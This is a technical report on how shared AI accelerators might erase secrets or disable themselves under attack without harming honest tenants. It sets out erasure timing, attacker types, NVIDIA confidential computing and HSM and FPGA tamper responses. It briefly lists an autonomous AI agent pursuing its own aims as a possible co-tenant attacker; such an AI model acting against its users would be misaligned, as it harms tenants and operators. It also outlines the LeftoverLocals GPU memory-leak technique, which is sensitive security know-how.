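# Erasing or Disabling Shared AI Accelerators Under Attack Without Harming Legitimate Users

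## Why erasing or disabling a shared accelerator is risky

An AI accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), together with its attached memory. Accelerators hold trained AI models that cost a great deal to make, and in the wrong hands accelerators can run work that a government wants to prevent. Engineers and policy researchers have therefore proposed that accelerators automatically erase their secrets or stop working when attacked. Smaller security devices have had such defences for decades. But an accelerator is expensive and often has many users, so a defence that suits a sealed box holding a few cryptographic keys can seriously harm people who have no part in the attack.

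Suppose a cloud server holds eight accelerators. A hospital's research group is training a model on four of them, a software company is running a chatbot on another three, and a student is renting the last one. A sensor in the casing detects a change in the electrical resistance of a wire mesh, which may be caused by a drill or by a technician leaning on the lid. If it is a drill, the intruder could reach the encryption keys very soon, so the response has to begin within milliseconds, which leaves no time to ask anyone in the building. The server's designers therefore have to decide in advance whether the circuit erases everything at once, including any work the hospital has not saved elsewhere, or waits for a second sign of an attack, in which case the intruder may get the secrets.

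### How tenants share accelerators

A tenant is a customer or user whose jobs run on hardware that others also use. Tenants may use the same chip in turn, in which case the operator has to clear the memory between jobs. They may also use it at the same time, each in a partition with its own part of the circuits and memory. Or one job may run across thousands of accelerators, each of which needs results from the others. Each chip may then have only one tenant, but the loss of one accelerator can hold up all the rest.

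*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an engineering study of security additions to AI chips, cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators. The job was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. Large training jobs can tolerate such interruptions because they regularly save checkpoints from which the work can resume. An erasure is worse than an ordinary crash if it also destroys the only key that decrypts the checkpoint, and a chip that has destroyed its own circuits is permanently unusable.

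### Erasure protects secrets, disablement prevents later use

A tamper response is an automatic action a device takes when its sensors detect interference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deleting keys when somebody opens the enclosure. The paper distinguishes this from tamper evidence, which does not stop an attack and only lets an inspector notice it quickly afterwards.

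Zeroization means erasing keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them from the device. The glossary entry *zeroization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that no information about the secret's value remain recoverable. An older definition that NIST also lists describes the method, which is to alter or delete the contents of the storage to prevent recovery. A command that only marks memory as free for reuse meets neither definition. In an accelerator, the secrets include cryptographic keys, the tenants' data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Weights and working data sit mainly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory inside the accelerator's package.

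Disabling an accelerator means preventing it from working, temporarily or permanently. Whether to erase or disable it depends on what the attacker wants. Against theft, *Technical Options* recommends deleting all data and keys and making the tampering known, so that no one later trusts the accelerator with new secrets. Against an attacker who wants to remove a restriction and keep using the chip, the paper recommends permanently disabling the chip before the restriction fails.

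Erasing a chip does not reliably disable it, because a thief can load new software and put the chip to work. Disabling it may leave behind a key that a well-equipped laboratory can read. Some designs try to get both effects from one action. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, mention deleting the key that a GPU needs to start. But the chip stays disabled only while the attacker lacks a working copy of the missing firmware (the chip's built-in control software), as *Technical Options* points out for a similar scheme. One rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak a copy that makes every disabled chip of that type usable again.

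Attacks also differ in how many chips they involve. Stealing a model may require breaking into only one device, so a designer protecting secrets can hardly tolerate a single miss. Evading a limit on use may require altering thousands or millions of chips, so a designer preventing misuse can tolerate several. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) accordingly aims to prevent unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, not to protect every chip. This matters for honest tenants because permanent disablement is harder to undo than erasure, and a cautious designer can more often accept the risk of waiting before disabling a chip.

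### Missed attacks, false alarms and forced triggers

A protective response can fail in three ways. The first is a missed attack, in which the response comes too late or not at all. For example, some enclosures derive their secret key from the physical properties of their walls, so drilling through a wall ruins the key. But *Technical Options* notes that measuring the walls may take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks unless the enclosure also has faster sensors.

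A false alarm is a trigger caused by a fault, the environment or maintenance rather than an attack. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alarms could disturb training in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each accelerator gave one false alarm in a hundred years, 16,000 of them would give 160 a year, or one every two to three days, and each one would disrupt a job that needs all the accelerators at once.

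In a forced trigger, an attacker deliberately sets off the response to deny service or destroy hardware. Designers can make a sensor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, at the risk of missing more attacks, but forced triggers are a separate problem because the sensor may be correctly detecting real interference. In Petrie's design, for example, the chip runs only while it holds an allowance, which it gains from a licence, a signed permission of limited extent. Petrie suggests circuits that detect deliberate voltage disturbances and reset the allowance to stop the attacker, but anyone able to cause such a disturbance could then halt the chip. Petrie lists preventing the blocking of legitimate use as a security goal, but this is not yet a tested safeguard.

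Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that shutting down a whole chip makes sense when the threat is certain and severe, but that it otherwise disrupts harmless jobs and creates a single point of failure. They propose slowing the chip instead. A single sensor reading is seldom enough to be certain of a threat.

### Who might attack, and what a trigger is worth to them

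The possible attackers differ in how near they can get to the hardware and in whether a trigger counts for them as a defeat.

- A co-tenant has paid for time on the same hardware. The aim may be to read a neighbour's data, but a rival who only wants to delay the neighbour's work would be content with a forced trigger. The human customer need not be the culprit: Ma and colleagues include an AI model running as an autonomous agent, which may pursue aims of its own even when an honest person launched it.
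- An outsider with stolen credentials never has to touch the machine. In Petrie's scheme, a thief who obtains the signing keys can issue unlimited licences. Someone who manages to destroy every copy of those keys can permanently disable all the chips that depend on them, which makes this the attacker with the widest reach.
- An insider, such as a technician or administrator, already has permission to be there. An insider can steal weights, or can open a casing, set off the response and call it a maintenance accident.
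- A physical intruder may be a burglar or a government seizing the building. If the intruder wants the secrets, a working response is a defeat. If the intruder came to wreck the data centre, it finishes the job.
- The hardware's owner may want to use the chips in ways that a law or treaty forbids. Disablement would cost the owner the chip, but erasure could be welcome if it also removed the records of earlier use.

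States can fill several of these roles, and they may have helped make the hardware. *Technical Options* considers a state that plants a hidden weakness in the protective system and later uses it to sabotage other countries' accelerators, openly or through subtle errors that slow their work.

An attacker's willingness to be caught also matters. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and greatly fear discovery, through those who spend heavily in secret, to those who spend heavily and do not care about being discovered. A spy stealing weights has good reason to avoid triggering the defense, because that would reveal the attempt. A saboteur has much less reason to avoid it, particularly if the result looks like a fault.

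### When the owner is the victim, and when the owner is the suspect

In a commercial cloud, the operator who owns the accelerators and the tenants who use them normally both want to keep thieves out, and both lose if the response goes wrong. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a plan for facilities that protect AI models from hostile states, addresses this setting. Because nobody suspects the operator of wanting to defeat the system, the operator can investigate an alarm, restore service afterwards and help set the sensor thresholds.

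If two countries sign a treaty to limit the training of powerful models, each may suspect the other of cheating on its own chips. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users' secrets, whereas here the users themselves could be the attackers. Export control raises a similar suspicion about buyers. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act is still a bill and would require ways to verify where advanced AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes region locking, which goes further by disabling a chip that cannot prove where it is.

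The two settings call for opposite treatment of the owner. A suspected owner cannot have the power to cancel a response, because a cheating owner would use it too, and nobody can simply accept the owner's word that an alarm was false. The settings also differ in what happens when a signal is missing. To protect data, *Technical Options* suggests that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal and that staff investigate when one doesn't arrive. In Petrie's design, a chip that stops receiving licences stops working, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. A broken network cable would therefore lead to an inspection under the *Technical Options* proposal, but under Petrie's it would stop the chip once its allowance ran out.

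Honest tenants fare worse in the second case, and many may be renting from an owner under suspicion. For example, a regulator who disables a cheating cloud company's accelerators also stops a hospital from training its model on them. The hospital has broken no rule, but it may have no standing with the regulator and no way to appeal in time.

One partial remedy is to prevent remote commands from triggering the physical tamper response. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sealed enclosure around the AI chip and a second processor that checks how the chip is used. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the secrets on both and could optionally blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The design separates the detection and response circuits from the checking processor so that no one can trigger them remotely,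 but someone with physical access could still do so by drilling into the enclosure.

### How far practice has got

The established technology is the hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that stores cryptographic keys and erases them if attacked. Enclosures of this kind have protected cryptographic processors for decades, but few devices have the highest US federal security rating, level 4 of the FIPS 140 standard. *Technical Options* counted four in 2025, from IBM and the company Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. It remained unclear how well the four would withstand an attack by a determined state.

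Accelerators already have some parts of a tamper-response system. NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks that its firmware has a valid signature before starting, so refusing to run is already a normal function of the chip. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, encrypts the traffic on every connection between its processors. This encryption protects data from eavesdroppers but does not respond to tampering. In 2025 NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing, which shields a tenant's data from the machine's operator, could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

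NVIDIA also rejects remote disablement outright. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs contain no kill switches and calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". As a chip seller, NVIDIA has commercial reasons to oppose them, but Ma and colleagues, who favour hardware controls, raise the same worry about a single point of failure.

The rest is still only proposed. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes, and cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Remote disablement also faces a political obstacle, since many states would refuse to give anyone else that much power over their computing.

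Applying the experience with HSMs to accelerators will take work. O'Gara and colleagues note that much hardware security research concerns smart cards and small controllers that use little power, while an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and packs several chips together. A sealed box around an accelerator has to let heat escape and still keep intruders out.

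## What has to be erased, and how quickly it can be done

A hardware security module mainly has to erase keys, and a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. An accelerator can hold hundreds of gigabytes of model weights and tenants' data, with further copies in its server and elsewhere in the data centre. Erasing only the accelerator's keys may therefore leave nearly everything of value in place.

### Where the secrets are

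An accelerator can erase its own memory, but many of the places that hold secrets are outside its control.

| Place | What it holds | Can the accelerator erase it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Key storage on the chip | Temporary session keys and a permanent identity key | Session keys, yes. The identity key, only with a circuit made for the purpose |
| Registers, caches and local memory | Fragments of the current computation | Yes |
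| HBM | Weights, tenants' inputs and intermediate results | Yes, while it has power and a working memory controller |
| Host memory | The tenant's program, its data and weights in transit | No, the server's main processor has to do it |
| Local disks | Stored models, data and logs | No, unless it holds the only decryption key |
| Other accelerators | Other parts or copies of the same model | No, each has to erase its own |
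| Checkpoints in remote storage | Saved weights and training state | No, unless it holds the only decryption key |

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out which keys NVIDIA's H100 uses in confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA publishes few details, so they intercepted the exchanges between the driver software and the chip and compared them with NVIDIA's patents. At the start of a session the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for the channels between them. These session keys are easy to erase. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, state that resetting the GPU or shutting down the tenant's virtual machine destroys them. (Hopper is the H100's generation, and Blackwell is the one after it.)

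The identity key is harder to remove. NVIDIA burns it into fuses during manufacture so that remote users can check that the GPU is genuine, and Gu and colleagues describe it as immutable. A designer could add a circuit that blows the key's remaining fuses, making every bit of the key read the same. But the GPU could then no longer prove that it is genuine, so tenants who require that proof could not use it again.

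Host memory is the working memory of the server's main processor, the CPU, and a server may have more of it than HBM. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 20.7 terabytes (TB) of HBM and up to 54 TB of CPU memory. In confidential computing, the CPU encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a temporary key, and destroying that key makes the contents unreadable. The accelerator cannot destroy the key itself, so its tamper response would have to signal the CPU over a connection that the intruder may already have cut.

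Disks and stored checkpoints keep their contents without power, and an accelerator under attack has no time to overwrite them. If they are encrypted, erasing the only decryption key makes them unreadable to the thief, but the tenant loses the data too. Recoverable erasure avoids this loss by keeping a protected copy of the key elsewhere.

How urgently the other accelerators need to be erased depends on how the operator has divided the model. If the 72 GPUs of a rack hold equal shares of one large model, an intruder who breaks into a single GPU gets about 1.4 percent of the weights, and the other 71 could reasonably keep working while staff investigate. If each GPU holds a complete copy of a smaller model, the intruder can get all the weights from one GPU, and erasing it doesn't protect the copies on the others.

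### Overwriting, destroying a key and cutting the power

Overwriting replaces the contents of memory with zeros or random data. It needs power, a working memory controller (the circuit that reads and writes the HBM) and a processor to issue the commands. Gu and colleagues describe two ways the H100 does this. When a program frees memory, the driver on the CPU prepares and signs commands that fill the freed memory with zeros, and a security processor on the GPU checks the signature before carrying them out. The security processor can also reset the whole GPU, which deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the rest of the server can reach it again. A reset is better in an emergency because an attacker who halts the CPU also stops the driver from sending commands.

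If the power or the controller fails partway through an overwrite, the memory not yet overwritten keeps its contents. An intruder who expects an overwrite will therefore try to interrupt it early.

Cryptographic erase destroys the key to encrypted data and leaves the encrypted data in place. It takes the same short time for a gigabyte as for a petabyte, and it works even on a disk that has already been stolen. But the data must have been encrypted before the attack, and the attacker must not be able to get another copy of the key. Cryptographic erase also does not erase data that the chip has already decrypted for computation.

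That condition is decisive for HBM, and the H100 does not meet it. NVIDIA's introduction to confidential computing on the H100 states that the HBM "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted". NVIDIA encrypts data entering and leaving the package, and assumes that few attackers can read the memory inside it. Gu and colleagues also report that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU runs.

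The evidence on Blackwell also suggests that HBM is unencrypted, but less explicitly. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on all paths into and out of the GPU, and Blackwell adds encryption on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, which Hopper left in plaintext. One sentence in their white paper mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could suggest encrypted HBM, but nothing else in the paper describes this. In the introduction to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) also write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory. However, their list of what the B200 encrypts includes copies between CPU and GPU, the command channel and NVLink, but not HBM.

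For the newer Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a whole rack, and SiliconANGLE (2026), like VentureBeat, describes encryption on the connections between processors. Neither statement establishes that the HBM is encrypted. Unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise for a particular product, a designer should assume that the weights in a current NVIDIA accelerator are in plaintext and that destroying a key will not remove them. Encrypting HBM is possible in principle, since CPU memory controllers already encrypt memory, but a Rubin GPU's controller would have to keep up with 19.2 TB per second.

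Cutting the power is the simplest response. HBM is dynamic memory, which stores each bit as an electrical charge that leaks away unless the chip keeps refreshing it, so without power the data gradually fades. Ordinary computer memory can stay readable for seconds after losing power, and for much longer when chilled. In a cold-boot attack, the intruder cools the memory, cuts the power and reads the contents before they fade. How long HBM keeps its data depends on the part and its temperature, so a designer who relies on a power cut has to measure this at the coldest temperature an attacker could produce.

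Unlike a plug-in memory module, HBM sits inside the accelerator's package, so an intruder cannot simply move it to another machine. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe the HBM carries a high risk of permanently damaging the silicon. If the intruder restores the power instead, the H100's firmware wipes the memory as it starts in confidential mode, so the intruder would have to bypass that firmware or read the memory without it. A power cut does not erase fused keys, disks or stored checkpoints.

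These methods work best in sequence. The accelerator should first destroy its keys, which is almost instantaneous, then overwrite the HBM, and finally switch off. Cutting the power earlier would stop the overwrite.

### How long it takes to overwrite HBM

No overwrite can finish faster than the memory can accept data, so the minimum time is the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth. NVIDIA gives the H100 in its SXM version, the one for large servers, 80 gigabytes (GB) of HBM and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second:

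80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.024 seconds, or 24 milliseconds.

A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second, so erasing all of its memory takes 15 milliseconds. This is faster than on the H100 because Rubin has 3.6 times the memory but 5.7 times the bandwidth. A full Vera Rubin rack also takes about 15 milliseconds if all 72 GPUs start together and each wipes its own HBM.

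The real time is longer, partly because the advertised bandwidth is a peak that the memory does not sustain for every pattern of writing. The sensor and its circuit also need time to register an attack. The accelerator then has to stop the running jobs, because a job that keeps writing could put secrets back into memory that was just cleared.

The wipe commands also take time. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver divides a large wipe into chunks and signs the commands for each one. The security processor checks every signature, signals after every chunk, and flushes the caches at the end so no old data remains there. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured about 16 microseconds to submit one ordinary piece of work in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 microseconds with the mode off. If a wipe command took as long as that confidential-mode submission, the 800 commands needed to wipe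 an H100 in 100-megabyte (MB) chunks would add about 13 milliseconds, and 1 MB chunks would add more than a second. An emergency design should therefore give the security processor one standing instruction to clear everything instead of relying on a queue of signed requests.

Host memory takes even longer to overwrite. A Rubin GPU shares up to 1.5 TB of CPU memory with one other GPU, over a link that carries 1.8 TB per second. Overwriting all of it across the link would take at least 0.8 seconds, more than fifty times as long as overwriting the GPU's own HBM, so destroying the CPU's encryption key is a much better choice.

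Drilling into the hardware would usually take much longer than 24 milliseconds, but an intruder can cut the power almost instantly by pulling out a connector. The accelerator then needs stored energy to finish the overwrite. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so an overwrite would need up to about 17 joules if it took 24 milliseconds and up to 700 joules if it took a second. A bank of capacitors beside the chip could plausibly supply 17 joules, but supplying 700 would require much more space, which is scarce in a server. A faster overwrite therefore also makes the protection easier to build.

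### What ordinary sharing left behind

Operators already erase accelerators every day between tenants. This routine erasure is easier than an emergency one, but some manufacturers still got it wrong.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that one program could read what another had left in a GPU's local memory, a small, fast working area inside each compute unit. In the test, one program filled local memory with a known value, and a second then read that memory without first writing to it. On a vulnerable GPU, the second program recovered the known value. The attacker needed no special privileges, and the code could be shorter than ten lines.

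The researchers tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google later confirmed it on some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm reported that their devices were unaffected, and two Intel GPUs showed no leak. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran a GPU program, or 181 MB for each query to a seven-billion-parameter language model. The attacker first used leftover weights to recognise which public model the victim was running. After that, the attacker needed only the input to the model's last layer, about 4 kilobytes, to recompute each piece of the answer, and obtained a nearly complete transcript of the victim's conversation with a chatbot. An erasure that clears 99.9 percent of an accelerator's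 memory may therefore still leave behind the few kilobytes an attacker needs.

By 1 February 2024, Imagination had released a fix and Qualcomm had patched some devices. Apple had protected its A17 and M3 chips and at least one older iPad, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked data in January. AMD was still considering what to do. The affected devices were mostly phones, laptops and desktop cards. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that allowed the leak, though they could not confirm it.

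One of AMD's drivers wiped local memory, but it ran the wipe as a separate program after the tenant's own. An attacker's program queued between the two could read the memory before the wipe began. Sorensen and Khlaaf concluded that the computation and the wipe have to form one uninterruptible step. An emergency erasure has to meet the same condition, because if another tenant's job can still run after the alarm, it may read memory that the erasure has not yet reached.

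### Routine clearing and emergency erasure

An H100 in confidential mode is normally wiped between tenants. According to NVIDIA, when a tenant shuts down, the host (the server containing the GPU) triggers a reset, and the GPU's firmware then wipes its state and memory. Unloading the driver destroys the session keys, and the GPU does not open a new session until a reset has wiped it. An operator therefore has to keep the driver loaded between jobs to avoid erasing a GPU by accident.

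Routine clearing can rely on conditions that an attack removes: the tenant has finished and saved its work, the power is steady, and the operator is cooperating. A one-second wipe delays the next tenant by a second, and if the wipe fails, the operator can withhold the GPU and try again.

In an emergency, the tenants are still working and there may be no second chance to erase the accelerator. The attacker may even be the operator, whose host triggers the reset on the H100. A hostile operator could withhold the reset to preserve the secrets, or trigger it to destroy a tenant's unsaved work. Nertney and Mandakolathur list denial of service among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing does not cover. A tamper response could reuse the H100's wiping firmware, but it would need its own sensors, trigger and reserve power.

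### What the NIST standards require

Two US standards deal with erasure, but neither was written for an accelerator under attack. The first, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), covers storage media that an organisation wants to reuse or throw away. Its current version, the second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 version. The public draft that NIST issued two months earlier defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". An organisation therefore has to decide which attacker it is guarding against before it can call a device clean.

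The compliance website Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guideline's three levels of sanitization. Clearing overwrites the storage that a user can reach and protects against casual recovery. Purging uses stronger methods, including cryptographic erase, to protect against recovery in a laboratory. Destroying means shredding or burning the medium. NIST says the new revision calls for organisations to run a sanitization programme instead of deciding case by case, and covers how far they can trust a vendor's implementation. Such trust is hard to establish for accelerators, because most of the firmware that does the wiping is secret.

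FIPS 140-3 covers cryptographic modules, the category that includes HSMs. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets requirements for their physical security and for how they manage "sensitive security parameters". As atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) explains, this term covers both critical parameters, such as secret keys, and public ones. *Tidying Up*, a chip-engineering blog post, sets out what the standard demands of zeroization:

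- The module must overwrite every secret with zeros, ones or random data.
- It must treat the overwritten values as inaccessible from then on.
- It must also erase checksums of the secrets, which could help an attacker confirm a guess.
- It must indicate to the user whether the erasure is complete.

NIST still adjusts the details, and its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records a September 2025 change to the guidance on the completion indicator. These requirements don't cover model weights or tenants' prompts, which are not security parameters under the standard. A security processor inside an accelerator could meet all the requirements while 80 GB of plaintext weights remained in the HBM next to it. A buyer who wants the weights erased too has to ask for that separately.

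### Proving that the memory is empty

A completion signal is reliable only if the channel that carries it is secure. When the H100 finishes wiping a block of memory, its security processor changes a value in shared memory that the driver watches. Gu and colleagues found that this value is unprotected, because the security processor can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. An attacker who controls the server cannot alter the wipe commands, because they are signed, but could tamper with the completion signal. Gu and colleagues disclosed this weakness to NVIDIA along with their other findings.

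Attestation offers indirect evidence that a GPU's memory has been erased. An H100 can sign a report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration, which the user compares with NVIDIA's reference values. If they match, the GPU is running genuine firmware, which NVIDIA says wipes the memory after a reset. But the report does not measure the memory's contents, so the user has to trust that the closed firmware does this.

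A proof of secure erasure lets a verifier confirm that a device has erased its memory without trusting the device. The verifier makes the device fill its memory with new data, which leaves no room for the old. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the idea to Perito and Tsudik in 2010. Their verifier sends as much random data as the device has memory, and the device has to send it back. Under the definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), the device must, at some moment during the test, hold a copy of the verifier's data that fills its entire writable memory.

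Filling an accelerator's memory with random data and reading it back would be slow. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, and Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on its encrypted connection to the CPU, so the data would take 18 seconds to arrive and about as long to return. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs avoided this transfer in 2011 with a scheme in which the verifier sends only a short random value. The device has to compute enough data from that value to fill its memory, and the verifier then requests a few results that the device can supply quickly only if it has stored them. But the computation grows with the square of the memory size, so an accelerator with 80 GB, which is 80,000 times the memory of a 1 MB device, would need 6.4 billion times the computation.

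A compromised device can also fake erasure by sending its secrets to a neighbouring device and retrieving them after the test, or by having the neighbour compute the answers. Most protocols therefore assume that the device can communicate only with the verifier. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that three new protocols remain secure even with an outside helper, as long as communication with the helper is relatively slow.

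Inside a modern rack, NVLink gives each Rubin GPU a bandwidth of 3 TB per second, so a GPU could move the entire contents of its HBM to a neighbour in a fraction of a second. To confirm erasure, an inspector would therefore have to test all 72 GPUs and the CPU memory at the same time, with the rack's outside connections cut. That might be feasible when a treaty inspector visits a data centre, but it would interrupt every tenant on the rack. The test would also show only that the rack is empty now, and could not rule out that someone had copied the weights beforehand.

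After an emergency, a signed receipt is more practical. The accelerator would erase the tenants' data and session keys, sign a statement confirming the erasure, and send it to the operator or an outside monitor. If the design also calls for destroying the accelerator's identity key, that would happen last, because the accelerator needs the key to sign the statement. If no receipt arrives, the erasure may have failed, or it may have succeeded just before the intruder destroyed the security processor. The operator cannot tell which, so it has to replace every key the accelerator held and treat the weights as stolen.

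## The range of responses, from a halted session to a destroyed chip

A device under attack can log the event and keep working, stop until somebody has checked it, or erase or disable itself. Thales, which makes HSMs, and Microchip, which makes configurable chips, already sell devices with several levels of response, and engineers have proposed harsher responses for accelerators. For honest tenants, the most important differences between responses are who can undo them and how long that takes.

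### Eight responses in order of severity

No accelerator offers all eight responses below, so the times are rough estimates based on the H100's reset, the Thales and Microchip devices, and how long operators need to reload data or replace hardware.

| Response | Speed | What is lost | Who can reverse it | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event and alert staff | Immediate | Nothing | Nothing to reverse | None |
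| Pause all work | Milliseconds | Computing time | The operator | Minutes, or as long as the investigation lasts |
| End one session | Milliseconds to seconds | One tenant's work since the last checkpoint | The tenant, by restarting the job | Minutes to hours |
| Erase session keys | Under a millisecond | Unsaved work in every session that used the keys | The tenants, by starting new sessions after a reset | Minutes to hours |
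| Erase all keys recoverably | Under a millisecond | Unsaved work, and access to stored data for a while | Whoever controls the outside copy | Minutes to days |
| Erase all keys for good | Under a millisecond, longer if the HBM is overwritten too | Unsaved work, and any data without a backup | Nobody, but tenants can reload backups | Hours to days, or never without a backup |
| Disable by fuse | Milliseconds to seconds | The chip and all unsaved work | Nobody | Days to months, for a replacement |
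| Destroy physically | Milliseconds | The chip, all unsaved work and perhaps nearby hardware | Nobody | Days to months, plus repairs |

The harsher responses are hardly slower than the mild ones, because a circuit can erase a 32-byte key about as fast as it can write a log entry. The mild ones may protect nothing, however, because a paused H100 still holds plaintext weights in its HBM, and an intruder already inside the casing can use the pause to reach them. A pause makes more sense when the likely cause is a fault, or when the threat is a tenant's program and stopping it ends the attack.

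How much a tenant can recover depends heavily on what it had stored elsewhere. A tenant with an hour-old checkpoint and a second copy of its key loses only about an hour of work to a permanent erasure.

### How Thales' Luna HSMs respond

Thales' Luna HSMs, which customers already use, combine several of these responses. One Luna can serve several applications, each with its own partition for keys, so a response can affect users who had nothing to do with its cause. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, the PCIe version, a card that plugs into a server, treats the following as tampering: an opened server case, removal of the card, extreme temperature, abnormal voltage, and a missing or empty battery.

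Small deviations in temperature or voltage only produce a warning, which clears when conditions return to normal. A low battery also produces a warning. Larger deviations halt the module. The security policy for the Luna K7 module (Thales, 2024) sets the temperature limits at −2 °C and 80 °C. The module also shuts down if its 5-volt supply falls below 4.76 volts or rises above 5.26, about 5 percent in either direction.

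A halted Luna normally keeps the keys it stores for its users. By default, the module's administrator, called the security officer, has to clear the alarm before the module can resume work or anyone else can log in. Some Lunas also store partition users' login data so that applications can reconnect automatically. A tamper event erases that data, so each partition's users have to log in again. On an accelerator with many tenants, a similar rule would affect every tenant even if the alarm concerned only one of them.

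The halt can also be hard to diagnose. A tamper event resets the card's connection to the server, so the server reports only a failed link until somebody reboots it. Staff who see the same message from an accelerator may assume an ordinary hardware fault and replace the card, losing the chance to investigate.

Customers who want a stronger response can turn on a policy called "decommission on tamper", which makes any tamper event delete all partitions and user roles. To recover, the customer has to clear the alarm, set up the module again, recreate the partitions and restore their contents from backup. Thales leaves this policy off by default, so even on a device built to protect keys, the owner can undo the standard response to an opened case. Removing the battery or letting it run flat decommissions the module whatever the policy. A customer can also turn off the requirement that an officer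 clear the alarm. With both policies off, which Thales advises against, a tamper event produces only a warning and leaves the keys accessible.

The module can be so forgiving because it encrypts its contents in layers. Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* distinguishes two keys:

- The master tamper key (MTK) provides a layer of encryption that exists mainly to handle tampering. An extreme temperature or voltage, or interference with the case, destroys the MTK, and the module restores it at the next reboot.
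- The key encryption key (KEK) encrypts nearly everything on the module. Decommissioning destroys it, as do a deliberate command to zeroize the module and three failed logins by the security officer. Nothing can restore the KEK, so the customer needs a backup.

In both cases the encrypted data stays where it was. The damage is permanent only if the module has nothing left from which to rebuild the missing key. According to the 2024 security policy, the KEK is stored in battery-backed memory designed for fast erasure, which probably explains why a dead battery has such drastic effects.

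Zeroizing a Luna module deletes every partition but keeps the auditor's role and configuration, while decommissioning deletes those too, according to Thales' *Comparing Zeroize, Decommission, Re-image, and Factory Reset*. If the owner is under suspicion, an inspector would prefer an erasure that keeps the audit function.

Permanent erasure can also happen by accident. The Luna card has two pins to which a customer can connect an external decommission switch. Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment* warns that static electricity, careless handling or a loose wire can trigger them. Since 2026 Thales has covered the exposed ends of the pins with silicone and fitted a protective plug. It also recommends that customers who don't need the switch disable it in the settings. Changing that setting erases the module, so customers should decide before storing any keys. An accelerator that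 was erased by a similar change would need its settings finalized before the first tenant arrived.

### How Microchip's FPGAs respond

Microchip's PolarFire chips are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. Thales decides most of how a Luna responds to each event, and the customer adjusts a few policies. A PolarFire instead signals the customer's own circuit, which can respond to the event or ignore it, according to Microchip's *Device-Level Anti-Tamper Features*. The customer can also connect extra sensors and use them to trigger a response, as Microchip's *Tamper Response* explains.

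Microchip's *Tamper Detection and Tamper Responses* describes four built-in responses:

- Disabling the inputs and outputs cuts the customer's circuit off from the ordinary pins. The chip keeps its contents.
- A security lockdown activates every access lock and cancels any permission to bypass one.
- A reset immediately powers down the customer's circuit and starts the chip again.
- Zeroization erases the stored data and keys.

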